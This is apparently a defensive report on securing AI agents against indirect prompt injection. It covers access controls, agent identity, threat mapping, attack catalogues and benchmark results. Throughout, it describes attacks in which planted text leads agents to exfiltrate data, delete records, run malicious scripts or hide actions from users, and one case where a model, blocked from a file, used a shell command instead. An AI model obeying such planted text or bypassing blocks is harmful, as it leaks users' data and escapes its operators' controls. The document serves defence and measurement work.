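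Least privilege (AC-6) suits agents better. If the agent has no access to the payment system, a web page can't make it pay anyone. But it is hard to decide beforehand what access the agent will need. An invoicing program performs the same steps every day, whereas an agent might discover halfway through a task that it needs a spreadsheet from another department. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable". If the company grants only the access it can foresee, the agent will keep stopping to ask for more. A successful attacker also gets any extra access the company grants to avoid these interruptions.

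An agent can be dangerous even if it has only the permissions it needs. To compare web prices with contract prices, the agent has to read both outsiders' text and private files, and fetching pages gives it a way to send data out. These are the three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta". The company could lower the risk by having an agent collect the public prices and an ordinary program compare them with the contracts.

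Input validation (SI-10) fits this problem worst of the controls, although it sounds the most relevant. It compares an input with a definition of what is acceptable. A date field, for example, can reject anything that isn't a date. The company can check a web page's size and file type, and strip out scripts and some kinds of hidden text. But the agent has to read ordinary language, and "send the contract to this address" is valid English, so this kind of check wouldn't reject it. SP 800-53 also has an enhancement of SI-10 for injection attacks, which suggests interfaces that keep data separate from commands. Language models have no such interface, as David C explained in the comparison with SQL injection.

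SI-10 is more useful for checking what the agent passes to its tools. When the model generates a request to send an e-mail, the surrounding software passes a recipient, a subject and a message to the mail tool. These are inputs too, and some have a definite format. The tool can check that the recipient is on the company's list of suppliers, just as a payment tool could reject amounts over $500. The company would then be treating its own model as an untrusted source, which is sensible when outsiders can influence the model's output. But the message is still free text, so this check wouldn't stop the agent from sending one supplier another's prices.

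### Giving an agent its own identity

AC-6 is hard to apply when the company can't distinguish the agent from the employee who uses it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, describes people who share their passwords with agents or run agents under their own accounts. The agent can then reach everything the employee can, and the logs don't show which of them acted. Developers also give agents long-lived access keys and often leave the keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it.

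The recommended alternative is to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating it. The credentials should expire quickly and work only for a narrow purpose. Much of the technology already exists. OAuth 2.0, for example, is a standard for giving one program limited access to another on a user's behalf, and SPIFFE is a framework for issuing identities to running software.

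In February 2026 NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which promotes standards for secure agents that can work together. It published the related concept paper by Booth and colleagues the same month, separately from its request for information on agent security. The paper proposes a project in which engineers would build example systems from commercial products and publish a practical guide. NIST has since published follow-up blog posts, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

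A separate identity for the agent limits the damage from a successful injection. If an employee can open 50,000 files but the agent's account can open only the 200 supplier contracts, an attacker who hijacks the agent can reach only those 200 contracts. The company can also suspend the agent without locking out the employee, and investigators can see which actions were the agent's.

But a separate identity doesn't show that the agent is still working for its user. Suppose the company also lets its agent e-mail suppliers, and the agent reads a web page containing instructions to send a contract to a supplier who is in fact the attacker. The mail server checks that the agent's credential is valid and unexpired, and that the agent may e-mail this supplier. The agent passes every check, so the contract goes out. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone who lacks its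 authority tricks it into using that authority.

Stronger proof of identity doesn't solve this. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes tying an agent's identity to verifiable facts, such as the signature of its current code and model, and checking them at every critical operation. These checks would detect altered software, but a prompt injection changes only the text in the prompt, so the code and model would still match their signatures. NIST recommends credentials that work only for a program holding a particular secret key. This makes a stolen credential much less useful, but a prompt injection attacker doesn't need to steal it because the agent uses it on their behalf.

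A more promising approach is to grant permission for a single action, such as "send this file to this supplier", rather than a general power such as "send e-mail". Standards for such requests already exist. But a hijacked agent would write the request itself, so something other than the agent has to check it against what the user wanted. The user could do this, but NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start to click "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending employees login prompts until one of them gives in. Letting an agent ask its user questions also creates another risk, because it can ask for a password.

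To address injection more directly, Booth and colleagues also propose tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from and using this to decide what the agent may do. They also ask whether permissions could change as the agent's context changes. For instance, the supplier agent might lose permission to send e-mail for the rest of a task after reading a page from the open web. Its permissions would then depend on what it had read as well as on its identity. This is still an area of interest in a concept paper, and NIST has not shown that it works in practice.

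Chains of agents make this harder. According to WorkOS, a company that sells login and access software, the problems begin when one agent starts a second, which then calls a third. If the first agent has read a malicious page, the third may receive the attacker's instruction from an agent with valid credentials. NIST mentions work on "transaction tokens", which would carry information about the original permission along the chain, so that each agent could receive less authority than the one before it. The tokens would limit what the third agent could do, but they wouldn't stop the instruction from reaching it.

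The proposed project is also narrow. Booth and colleagues plan to focus on agents inside companies, where an organisation has more control, and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later. They exclude retrieval-augmented generation, which is essentially what Copilot was doing in the EchoLeak attack, so the guide might not cover the best-documented case of this kind.

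## How do organisations find where outside content can cause harm?

A company can't write a sensible rule about where information may flow (AC-4), or give an agent only the access it needs (AC-6), until it knows what the agent reads and what it can do afterwards. In practice, the AI RMF's Map function involves working this out. NIST doesn't prescribe a method, but the data-flow diagrams that security engineers have long drawn for ordinary software also work well here. The team lists every source the system reads and who could write to each one. It then traces what the model can reach and do after reading each source, and marks where the level of trust changes.

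### Sources and their writers

Anything that can enter the prompt belongs on the list, because the model receives all of it as one stream of tokens. Product descriptions are a poor guide to this. A sales assistant that answers questions about customer records sounds as if it reads only the company's own data. A sample of complete prompts from the logs is more reliable, since it includes the text that the software adds without showing it to the user. E-mail and web pages will be on anyone's list, but other sources are easier to miss:

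| Source | Who could write to it | Why a team might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar entries | Anyone who can send an invitation | They appear in the employee's own calendar |
| Search results | The owners of the pages found | Titles and extracts enter the prompt even if the agent opens no page |
| Customer records | Anyone who fills in a web form | They sit in the company's own database |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the agent had read when it saved the note | The agent wrote the note |
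| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems | Users rarely see them |
| Other agents' messages | Anyone whose text those agents have read | They come from a known system with valid credentials |
| Code comments and documentation | Contributors to any library the project uses | They look like part of the code |

Memory needs particular care because an attack can take effect long after the agent reads the malicious content. Some agents save notes, such as a user's preferences, and load them into later prompts. If an attacker uses a web page to get an agent to save a note that invoices should go to a new address, the attacker has to succeed only once. The note could take effect weeks later in a different conversation, when the page may no longer exist.

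Tool descriptions are a less familiar source of outside content. The software puts a short description of each tool into the prompt so that the model can tell when to use it. An instruction in the description can therefore influence the agent even if the agent never uses the tool. The tool's supplier usually writes the description and may be able to change it after the customer has approved the tool.

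Organisations should mark each source according to who could have written or altered its contents, wherever they store it. In 2025, Sasi Levi and Noma Security attacked Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent product, through a web form where potential customers leave their details. These details go into the customer database of the company using Agentforce. When an employee asked the agent about the new entry, the agent followed the instructions in it and put other customers' e-mail addresses into the web address of an image (Willison, 2026).

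Teams can mark each source by who can write to it, using a simple scale such as "employees only", "known outsiders" and "anyone". Each source takes the mark of its least trusted writer. If outside contractors can edit three files in a folder of 400, the team should mark the whole folder "known outsiders", unless the software can keep those three files out of the prompt. Text that an agent produces takes the mark of the least trusted source that went into it, so a meeting summary on an internal wiki counts as outside content if it draws on a customer's slides.

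In a large company, nearly every document draws on some outside text, directly or through earlier documents, so a map that marks all of them as risky isn't useful. Teams will have to stop tracing outside text at some point, perhaps at documents that an employee has rewritten in their own words. A planted sentence can easily survive copying and pasting, but it is less likely to survive rewriting. Teams should record where they decide to stop, because the decision rests on an assumption about how much effort attackers will make.

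### What the model can reach

For each outside source, the team asks what the model could read and do once text from that source is in the prompt. The answer depends on what the agent's accounts and tools permit, which may be more than the settings suggest. Google's coding tool Antigravity, for example, refused by default to open files that a project had excluded from version control, which often hold passwords and keys. Willison describes a test in which the company PromptArmor planted instructions on a web page, and the model, blocked from opening such a file, tried to print it with a shell command instead. A team that relied on the default setting would have wrongly recorded that the model had no access to passwords.

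It also helps to list the actions for each system, for example "customer database: read, edit, delete". OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions are authorised there.

Ways for data to leave are harder to spot than ways for text to enter. Willison's collection includes several that a careful team could have overlooked:

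- In the workplace software Notion, a PDF with white text on a white background told the agent to put a client list into a web address and pass it to the search tool. Most people think of search as a way to bring information in.
- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could e-mail the user's own inbox without approval. Those messages could include images from outside servers, so the user could leak data by opening one.
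- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could connect only to approved domains, but Anthropic's own was among them. PromptArmor built an attack in which the agent uploaded the user's files there, into the attacker's account.

A team can test each tool by asking whether any part of a request, including the address, reaches a computer where someone else can read it. This is a better test than asking only whether the agent can e-mail strangers, to which a team might well have answered "no" in all three cases.

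The trace should continue past the agent's own actions. If an agent writes a support ticket that a second agent reads, an outsider's text may reach everything the second agent has access to.

The team can then mark the trust boundaries, which are the points where data or commands pass between parts of the system that the team trusts to different degrees. There is one where outside text enters the prompt and another between the model and its tools. The second is easy to miss because in ordinary software both sides would be the company's own code. But once a model has read text from a stranger, its requests deserve no more trust than that stranger. Stored memory and every link between agents also need boundaries. Engineers will later place most of their controls at these points.

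New connections make the map out of date. An employee who links a calendar to an assistant may be letting anyone send text to that assistant, so the team needs to hear about such changes when they happen.

### Two rules for spotting dangerous combinations

Even a modest agent may have dozens of routes on its map. Two short rules help to pick out the dangerous ones.

The "lethal trifecta", which came up earlier in connection with EchoLeak, is a combination of three capabilities. As Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, defines them, they are:

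- access to the user's private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any mechanism that could bring text or images under an attacker's control to the model
- the ability to "externally communicate" in a way that would let an attacker steal that data

An attacker can easily trick an AI agent into sending private data out if the agent can read outside content, access private data, and send information to outsiders. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft. A single tool can provide all three. GitHub's official connector for AI agents could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, open private code, and publish proposed changes where an outsider could see them.

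Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and on a 2019 guideline for programmers working on the Chromium browser. The Chromium guideline, which Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes, allows no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Under Meta's version, until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent may have no more than two of these properties within a session:

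- A: it "can process untrustworthy inputs"
- B: it "can have access to sensitive systems or private data"
- C: it "can change state or communicate externally"

Changing state means altering something, such as by editing a file or making a booking. An agent that needs all three properties without starting a new session should not act autonomously and needs, at a minimum, supervision through human approval "or another reliable means of validation".

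Meta's example is an e-mail assistant. Its developer could let it read only mail from trusted senders, which leaves B and C, or cut it off from private data, which leaves A and C. The developer could also keep A and B and let the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. All three designs have drawbacks, and restricting the senders fails if an attacker breaks into a trusted sender's account.

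Suppose a hotel has an agent that reads guests' messages and can change or cancel bookings, but can't send anything outside the hotel. If a message tells the agent to cancel every booking in August and it complies, the harm is severe even though no data has leaked. The agent doesn't have the lethal trifecta, because it can't send data out. Willison (2025) acknowledges this gap in *New prompt injection papers*, writing that the trifecta covers only data theft and that prompt injection can have worse results. Under the Rule of Two, the agent needs supervision because it reads guests' messages (A), has access to the booking system (B) and can cancel bookings (C).

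The Rule of Two can miss a risk when an agent handles only public data. For example, a museum's agent might read visitors' comments and correct captions in a public photo archive, using an account that can also delete photos. Because the archive contains nothing private, the museum might well conclude that the agent has only untrusted input (A) and the ability to change state (C), and so meets the rule. An attacker could still make the agent delete the only copies of the photos.

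Willison raised this objection soon after Meta published the rule, because Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Meta changed the label to "lower risk", and Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher there, replied that B covers any sensitive system, private or not. An agent without B can therefore write only to systems that don't matter for the user's security, such as a sandbox. On Ayzenberg's reading, the museum's archive counts as B and the rule works. But the museum can apply the rule only if it already knows which systems matter, which is much of what it hoped to learn.

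The rule also applies only within a session, so it can miss outside content that an agent carries over in memory. An agent might save a note while reading the open web on Monday, then load it on Tuesday in a session with access to the payroll. Unless the team has marked the note as outside content, Tuesday's session seems to have only B and C.

Meta allows an agent to change its properties during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts by browsing the web without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The web text is still in the prompt after the switch, so the team should also remove permission to edit and delete, which the example doesn't mention. Otherwise, a planted instruction could still make the agent destroy internal files.

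Neither rule helps much with an agent that only gives advice. Suppose a bank's agent reads a loan applicant's documents alongside the bank's private files and writes an assessment for a loan officer. It can't send or change anything, so it has only A and B. Hidden text in the documents could still lead to a glowing assessment and a bad $2 million loan. Meta says its rule is not enough to prevent "lower consequence outcomes" such as misinformation in an agent's answer, but a bad loan of that size would not be minor for this bank.

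Even so, the Rule of Two is the better first check. Its properties are broader than the trifecta's, so any agent that combines the whole trifecta in one session also breaks the Rule of Two. A team short of time could apply only this rule, then check the agent's memory and the people who act on its advice.

### What the attack catalogues add

Teams can use the rules to find dangerous combinations, but the rules don't cover how an attacker would exploit them. To work that out, teams can check each trust boundary on the map against published catalogues of attacks to see which could happen there.

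NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* taxonomy (AI 100-2, March 2025) is most useful for its definitions and reference numbers. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015, under three kinds of harm: loss of availability, integrity and privacy. A team that checks each source against all three is less likely to think only about leaks. The taxonomy also describes techniques that affect what the map must cover. For example, in a multi-stage injection the planted text sends the model to another page with further instructions, so the map has to include pages the agent could visit as well as those it normally visits.

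The 2025 edition has only a short section on agents, in which Vassilev and colleagues say security research on them is at an early stage. The November 2026 draft, SP 2400-102, has a general index of attacks and a new index of attacks on agents, which NIST says allows "fine-grain referencing". Teams can start using the new entries, but should expect some to change before the final version.

*ATLAS* (2026), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes how attacks unfold. It groups attackers' techniques under 16 tactics, which are the aims an attacker may have, such as gaining initial access, keeping a foothold, moving to other systems and stealing data. The Impact tactic includes destroying or tampering with data, so a team that worked through the tactics for the hotel's agent would find the mass cancellation that the trifecta does not cover.

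ATLAS also labels each technique by the strength of the evidence for it. According to MITRE's release notes, *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. The labels help organisations estimate likelihood under Map 5.1, but only roughly, because "Realized" doesn't indicate how often attackers have used a technique, and a "Feasible" technique may become common within months.

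The same release added "AI Agent Context Poisoning", with separate entries for an agent's memory and for a conversation thread. It was one of 14 agent techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE developed with the security company Zenity. MITRE now publishes monthly releases. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from one collaboration with industry. A team that consulted ATLAS only when it launched its agent would now have an outdated list.

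The tactics also help compare attacks on the same product. MITRE (2026) used them to map attacks on OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. A company can look for chokepoints in its own map. If six routes to the customer database all pass through one shell tool, restricting that tool deals with all six.

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common flaws in web applications, publishes much shorter catalogues, with ten entries each, that are easy to get through in a meeting. The 2026 list for language model applications starts with prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency, which means giving a system more power to act than is safe, rose from sixth place to third.

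Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, says in OWASP's announcement (2026) that this edition of its list was the first to compare the experts' ranking with a large body of incident data. He says the two match most clearly on excessive agency. They match less well on prompt injection, which ranked first despite few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Attacks may still be rare, or victims may not notice them or may record only the resulting leak. The ranks are also hard to interpret because the entries overlap. EchoLeak, for example, began with a prompt injection and ended in the disclosure of sensitive information, so it could be counted under either entry.

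For agents, OWASP's separate list of December 2025 is the better choice. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe its entries:

- goal hijacking
- misuse of tools
- abuse of identity and privileges
- supply chain vulnerabilities
- unexpected code execution
- poisoning of memory and context
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
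- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents

The list is a good check on the source inventory because it covers memory, tools from suppliers and messages between agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten entries "are not theoretical risks", and they name an incident or attack for six. They cite EchoLeak as an example of goal hijacking and Amazon's coding assistant Q as a case of legitimate tools used destructively. They name no incident or attack for communication between agents or cascading failures, so the evidence for those seems thinner.

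A small team could reasonably begin with OWASP's agent list, use ATLAS to trace the most worrying attack routes from start to finish, and record its findings under NIST's reference numbers. Working through every catalogue in full would take a long time and turn up the same attacks repeatedly.

### The consequence for this organisation

A catalogue of attacks cannot show how much harm a successful attack would do to a particular company. Vassilev and colleagues say that their taxonomy "deliberately leaves aside" how organisations should make decisions about AI systems in light of the attacks. A taxonomy could hardly settle those decisions, because the same attack can be a nuisance in one company and a catastrophe in another. A leaked calendar might embarrass a florist, but at a law firm it could reveal a merger before the announcement.

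The hotel can estimate its loss. Suppose it takes 200 bookings a day, worth $150 each, and backs up its database every night. If the agent deletes the database just before the next backup, the hotel loses the records of up to 200 bookings, worth $30,000. With weekly backups, it could lose 1,400 bookings, worth $210,000. The attack, the model and the catalogue entry are the same in both cases, but the loss depends on the backup schedule, which may not appear on a map of the AI system.

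The security team probably can't fill in these figures alone. The reservations manager knows how many guests would turn up to find no room, and the finance department knows what refunds would cost. They can also say whether the hotel could reverse the damage, how soon anyone would notice and whether the harm would fall on the hotel or its guests. Regulators' risk tiers, which sort systems into broad classes, can't replace these answers.

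Once the team has recorded the consequence of each route, it can rank the routes by priority. A route that anyone can write to and that ends in an irreversible action belongs near the top, even if ATLAS labels the technique only "Feasible". A route that is open only to employees and ends in a poorly written summary can wait.

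## How is the risk measured?

A hotel that has ranked the routes into its booking agent knows which attacks would do the most harm, but not how likely the agent is to obey a planted instruction. Attacking the agent is the most direct way to measure that likelihood and to carry out the security evaluation under Measure 2.7.

Most tests produce an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate depends heavily on who writes the attacks, how many tries the attacker gets and what counts as success. For example, published rates for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, include both 0.5% and 63%, and both are correct for the tests that produced them.

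### A simulated workplace

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) simulates a workplace, so testers don't need a real bank account to find out whether an agent will send money to a stranger. Its four environments are an office workspace with e-mail, a calendar and cloud storage; a bank; a travel booking service; and the team chat program Slack. The first version had 97 legitimate jobs for the agent, called user tasks, and a smaller set of malicious ones, called injection tasks. Pairing user tasks with injection tasks from the same environment gave 629 test cases, and newer versions have more than 900.

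In one test case, the user might ask the agent to summarise the unread e-mails and forward the summary to the team lead. One of the e-mails contains an instruction to send the user's calendar to an outside server. The agent works through the task with simulated tools, and a short program then checks whether the calendar was sent to that server. If it was, the attack succeeded, so no person or second model has to judge whether the agent seemed compromised.

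*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes two more details that affect the scores. The planted text sits inside realistic content, such as the body of an e-mail, instead of at the end of a tool's response. AgentDojo also gives the agent each injection task as an ordinary user request. If the agent fails even then, a low attack success rate reflects the agent's lack of ability rather than resistance to the attack, and the protection may disappear when the company upgrades to a better model.

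Besides the attack success rate, the benchmark records how many user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking and how many it completes under attack. The hotel needs all three numbers. An agent that refuses to open any message has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. If an agent ignores the planted instruction but abandons the guest's request, the attacker has still done some damage, which the attack success rate doesn't include.

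### The hijacking tests of January 2025

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes an experiment using AgentDojo. "Agent hijacking" here means indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. The institute tested agents running on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a demanding choice because this model was among the best in AgentDojo at resisting such attacks.

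The staff first spent several days fixing bugs in the benchmark and adding more serious injection tasks. In one, the agent had to download and run a program from an untrusted address, which would let an attacker take over the user's computer. In others, it had to send out all of the user's cloud files, or e-mail a personalised phishing message to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently complied with all three kinds of task.

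They then tested whether the model would still resist attacks written specifically for it. With red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, they developed new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in the Workspace environment. They measured the results on other Workspace tasks they had held back, so an attack couldn't score well merely because it was fitted to the tasks used to develop it. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest attack that came with the benchmark.

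The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack environments, which they were not designed for. CAISI concludes that real attackers may succeed without detailed knowledge of the target system. The 81% figure comes from a single model that is now two years old, so it is not a failure rate for agents in general. The gap between the two figures is more useful today. A company that had run only the standard test would have estimated the attack success rate at about a seventh of what a few capable people could achieve.

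### What an average hides

CAISI also looked at five injection tasks separately:

- sending a harmless e-mail to an untrusted recipient
- downloading and running a malicious script
- sending a two-factor authentication code to an untrusted recipient
- sending a customised phishing e-mail to everyone the user is meeting that day
- e-mailing out the user's five largest cloud files, deleting the originals and sending the user a ransom demand

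The average success rate was 57%, but it varied widely between tasks. The malicious script had a high success rate and severe consequences. File theft succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing it, since losing a large amount of data matters much more than one stray e-mail.

Suppose two agents each average 20% across these five tasks, but one always sends the harmless e-mail and the other always runs the malicious script, while both resist everything else. The second agent is more dangerous, but only the separate results show this. The hotel should therefore record a separate rate for each harmful action on its map, including the cancellation of bookings.

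Averages across different kinds of task have the same weakness. In the large contest described below, attackers succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.9% of attempts when it used ordinary software tools, but in 16.2% when it operated a computer with a mouse and keyboard.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can usually send more than one e-mail. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

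1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 10% chance per attempt, ten independent attempts give the attacker a 65% chance of getting through at least once.

This formula overestimates the success rate in CAISI's tests. The staff repeated each of the five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. With *p* = 0.57 and *k* = 25, the formula gives a chance below one in a billion that all 25 attempts fail, so the predicted success rate is practically 100%, about 20 percentage points higher than the measured rate.

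Part of the explanation is that 57% is an average over unequal tasks. If the attack succeeded 71% of the time on each of four tasks and never on the fifth, the average for one attempt would be 57%. After 25 attempts, it would almost certainly have succeeded on those four but still not on the fifth, which gives 80%. The real rates were surely less tidy, but any such spread has this effect, because repeating an attack helps only on tasks where it sometimes works.

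Repeated attempts on the same task aren't independent from the tester's point of view, because the model, the planted text and the tools stay the same and only the random element in the model's choice of words changes. Ten failures in a row are evidence that the attack works poorly on that model, so the tester should lower their estimate of the eleventh attempt's chance of success. Some tests remove even the random element. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models through AgentDojo with the "temperature" set to zero, so that a model always picks its most likely next token. A tester would learn very little from repeating the same attack under that setting.

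Results for Claude Opus 4.5 show the same pattern over a longer run. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt. The formula does well at first and then goes badly wrong:

| Attempts | Predicted from 4.7% | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 4.7% |
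| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

A company should measure the risk of a hundred attempts by testing a hundred attempts, not by calculating it from the result of one. If it does calculate the risk that way, it should at least treat the answer as a rough upper limit for an attacker who keeps sending the same thing.

An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. They can reword a refused message, and the tenth version may be much more likely to work than the first. Losses also cluster because the attempts are not independent. Anthropic points out in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the report on tests that a developer publishes with a model) that an attacker can send the same e-mail to a thousand inboxes. If the text works on the model behind those inboxes, many of them may be compromised on the same morning. An insurer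 that treated them as a thousand independent risks would badly underestimate the losses on the worst day.

### Why fixed tests flatter

A benchmark is convenient because every model faces the same attacks. But those attacks are public or at least old, so developers can train their models to resist them, while attackers can use new ones. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, who ran a large public contest to collect fresh attacks, point to defences with a reported attack success rate of 0% that attackers bypassed after adapting to them.

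*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that Gray Swan held in late 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered software tools, coding and operating a computer screen. In each scenario, the participant could write text in one place that an outsider might control, such as a code comment, a product review or an advertisement on a web page. In one, the participant had to write a fake marketing e-mail that made an assistant mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary.

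In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also did not mention it in its final answer. This requirement makes sense because a user who sees only a normal summary has no reason to investigate. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model scored the final answer.

Participants in a large red-teaming competition made 271,588 attempts to attack AI agents, of which 8,648, or about 3.2%, succeeded. Every model failed at least once, and the attackers' success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasizes the large differences between models and recommends such comparisons to people choosing a model for an agent. A model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it resisted attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese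 company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attackers succeeded against them 8.5% and 4.8% of the time, respectively.

Afterwards, the researchers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, at rates from 44% to 81%. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 would therefore have scored perfectly on a test set built from attacks on weak models, although participants had found attacks that worked on it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

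Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to a single-turn attack. They have some reason to, since participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger, and a stranger sending an e-mail usually knows neither. But I don't think a company should treat 0.5% as the worst case. The figure counts every draft as an attempt, including those by beginners. It also leaves out harmful actions that the agent then mentioned to the user, and an attacker who wants a payment may not care whether the victim finds out soon afterwards. With those actions included, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16% of the time, roughly double its official rate.

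The success rate per attempt can understate the risk because attackers can test attacks before sending them. At a 0.5% success rate, finding an attack that works on Opus 4.5 takes about 200 attempts on average, and anyone with an account can make those attempts in private. At least half of the successful attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again when rerun on the same model. The victim receives only an attack that has already worked, so 50% is a better estimate of its chance of success than 0.5%, at least if the victim's agent resembles the one the attacker tested on.

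The rates for Opus 4.5 now look less contradictory:

| Measure, for Claude Opus 4.5 | Rate |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the contest, drafts included | 0.5% |
| Reruns of attacks that had beaten any model in the contest | 2.5% |
| One attempt with a strong attack, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% |
| Contest scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 35.1% |
| 100 attempts, Gray Swan benchmark | 63.0% |

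A supplier could truthfully advertise any of these, so a buyer should ask how many attempts the attackers made, whether they could adapt, and what the attack had to achieve.

### Results from 2026

The rates for leading models fell during 2026, although the tests changed along with the models. Most of the figures are for Claude models because Anthropic publishes the most detail. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and The Decoder compared the results with those of other Claude models.

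| Model | Test and conditions | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan indirect injection benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
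| Claude Fable 5 | Same benchmark | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Same benchmark | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent in Anthropic's own software | 129 scenarios | 0% |

The rows for Opus 4.6 show that the risk depends heavily on the task. The model resisted every attack in a coding environment, but attacks usually succeeded eventually when it operated a screen. A company that used it for both would need to plan for the higher risk. Safeguards around the model helped, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded more than half the time.

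Opus 5's zero attack success rate in the browser is a real advance, but 129 scenarios can't establish that the true rate is zero. If attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time, they would still fail in all 129 scenarios in about one of every twenty such tests. That calculation assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will try, which nobody can guarantee.

According to the September card for Fable 5.1, Gray Swan's benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose from its contests because they worked on several models. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model on the benchmark so far. The Claude models ran without Anthropic's safeguards specifically against prompt injection, so the deployed products may be more robust than these scores suggest.

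The scores may also overstate how well the models resist attacks. Anthropic found that models used as targets in the contests did worse on the benchmark, because participants had tailored attacks to them. It now reports results only for models that were not targets. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but every reported score comes from attacks people wrote for other models. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% shows how much that can matter. In some scenarios, one of Anthropic's filters also passes the request to the older Opus 4.8, which answers instead of Fable 5.1, so the score reflects a combination of the two.

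Comparing suppliers is even harder. VentureBeat reviewed documents that the large developers had published by about the middle of the year. It found that Anthropic reported results for four kinds of work and for repeated attempts, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, for known attacks on the connectors that link the model to other services. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta used AgentDojo. A customer can't tell from these documents which company's agent is safest, because a score on known attacks and an attack success rate after 100 attempts measure different things.

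More independent evidence should follow. Gray Swan repeated its contest five times between January and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. In November, Reflection was also co-sponsoring a three-week bug bounty in which participants attack production agents, meaning the model together with the software that customers use. The bounty comes closer to the hotel's situation than a test of the model alone. But no outside test includes the hotel's own tools, permissions and guest messages, so the hotel still has to plant instructions in a copy of its own system and repeat the test when it changes the model or adds a connection.

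### How often do real attacks happen?

Tests estimate how often an attempted attack succeeds. The likelihood of harm also depends on how often people attempt attacks, and the evidence on that is much weaker.

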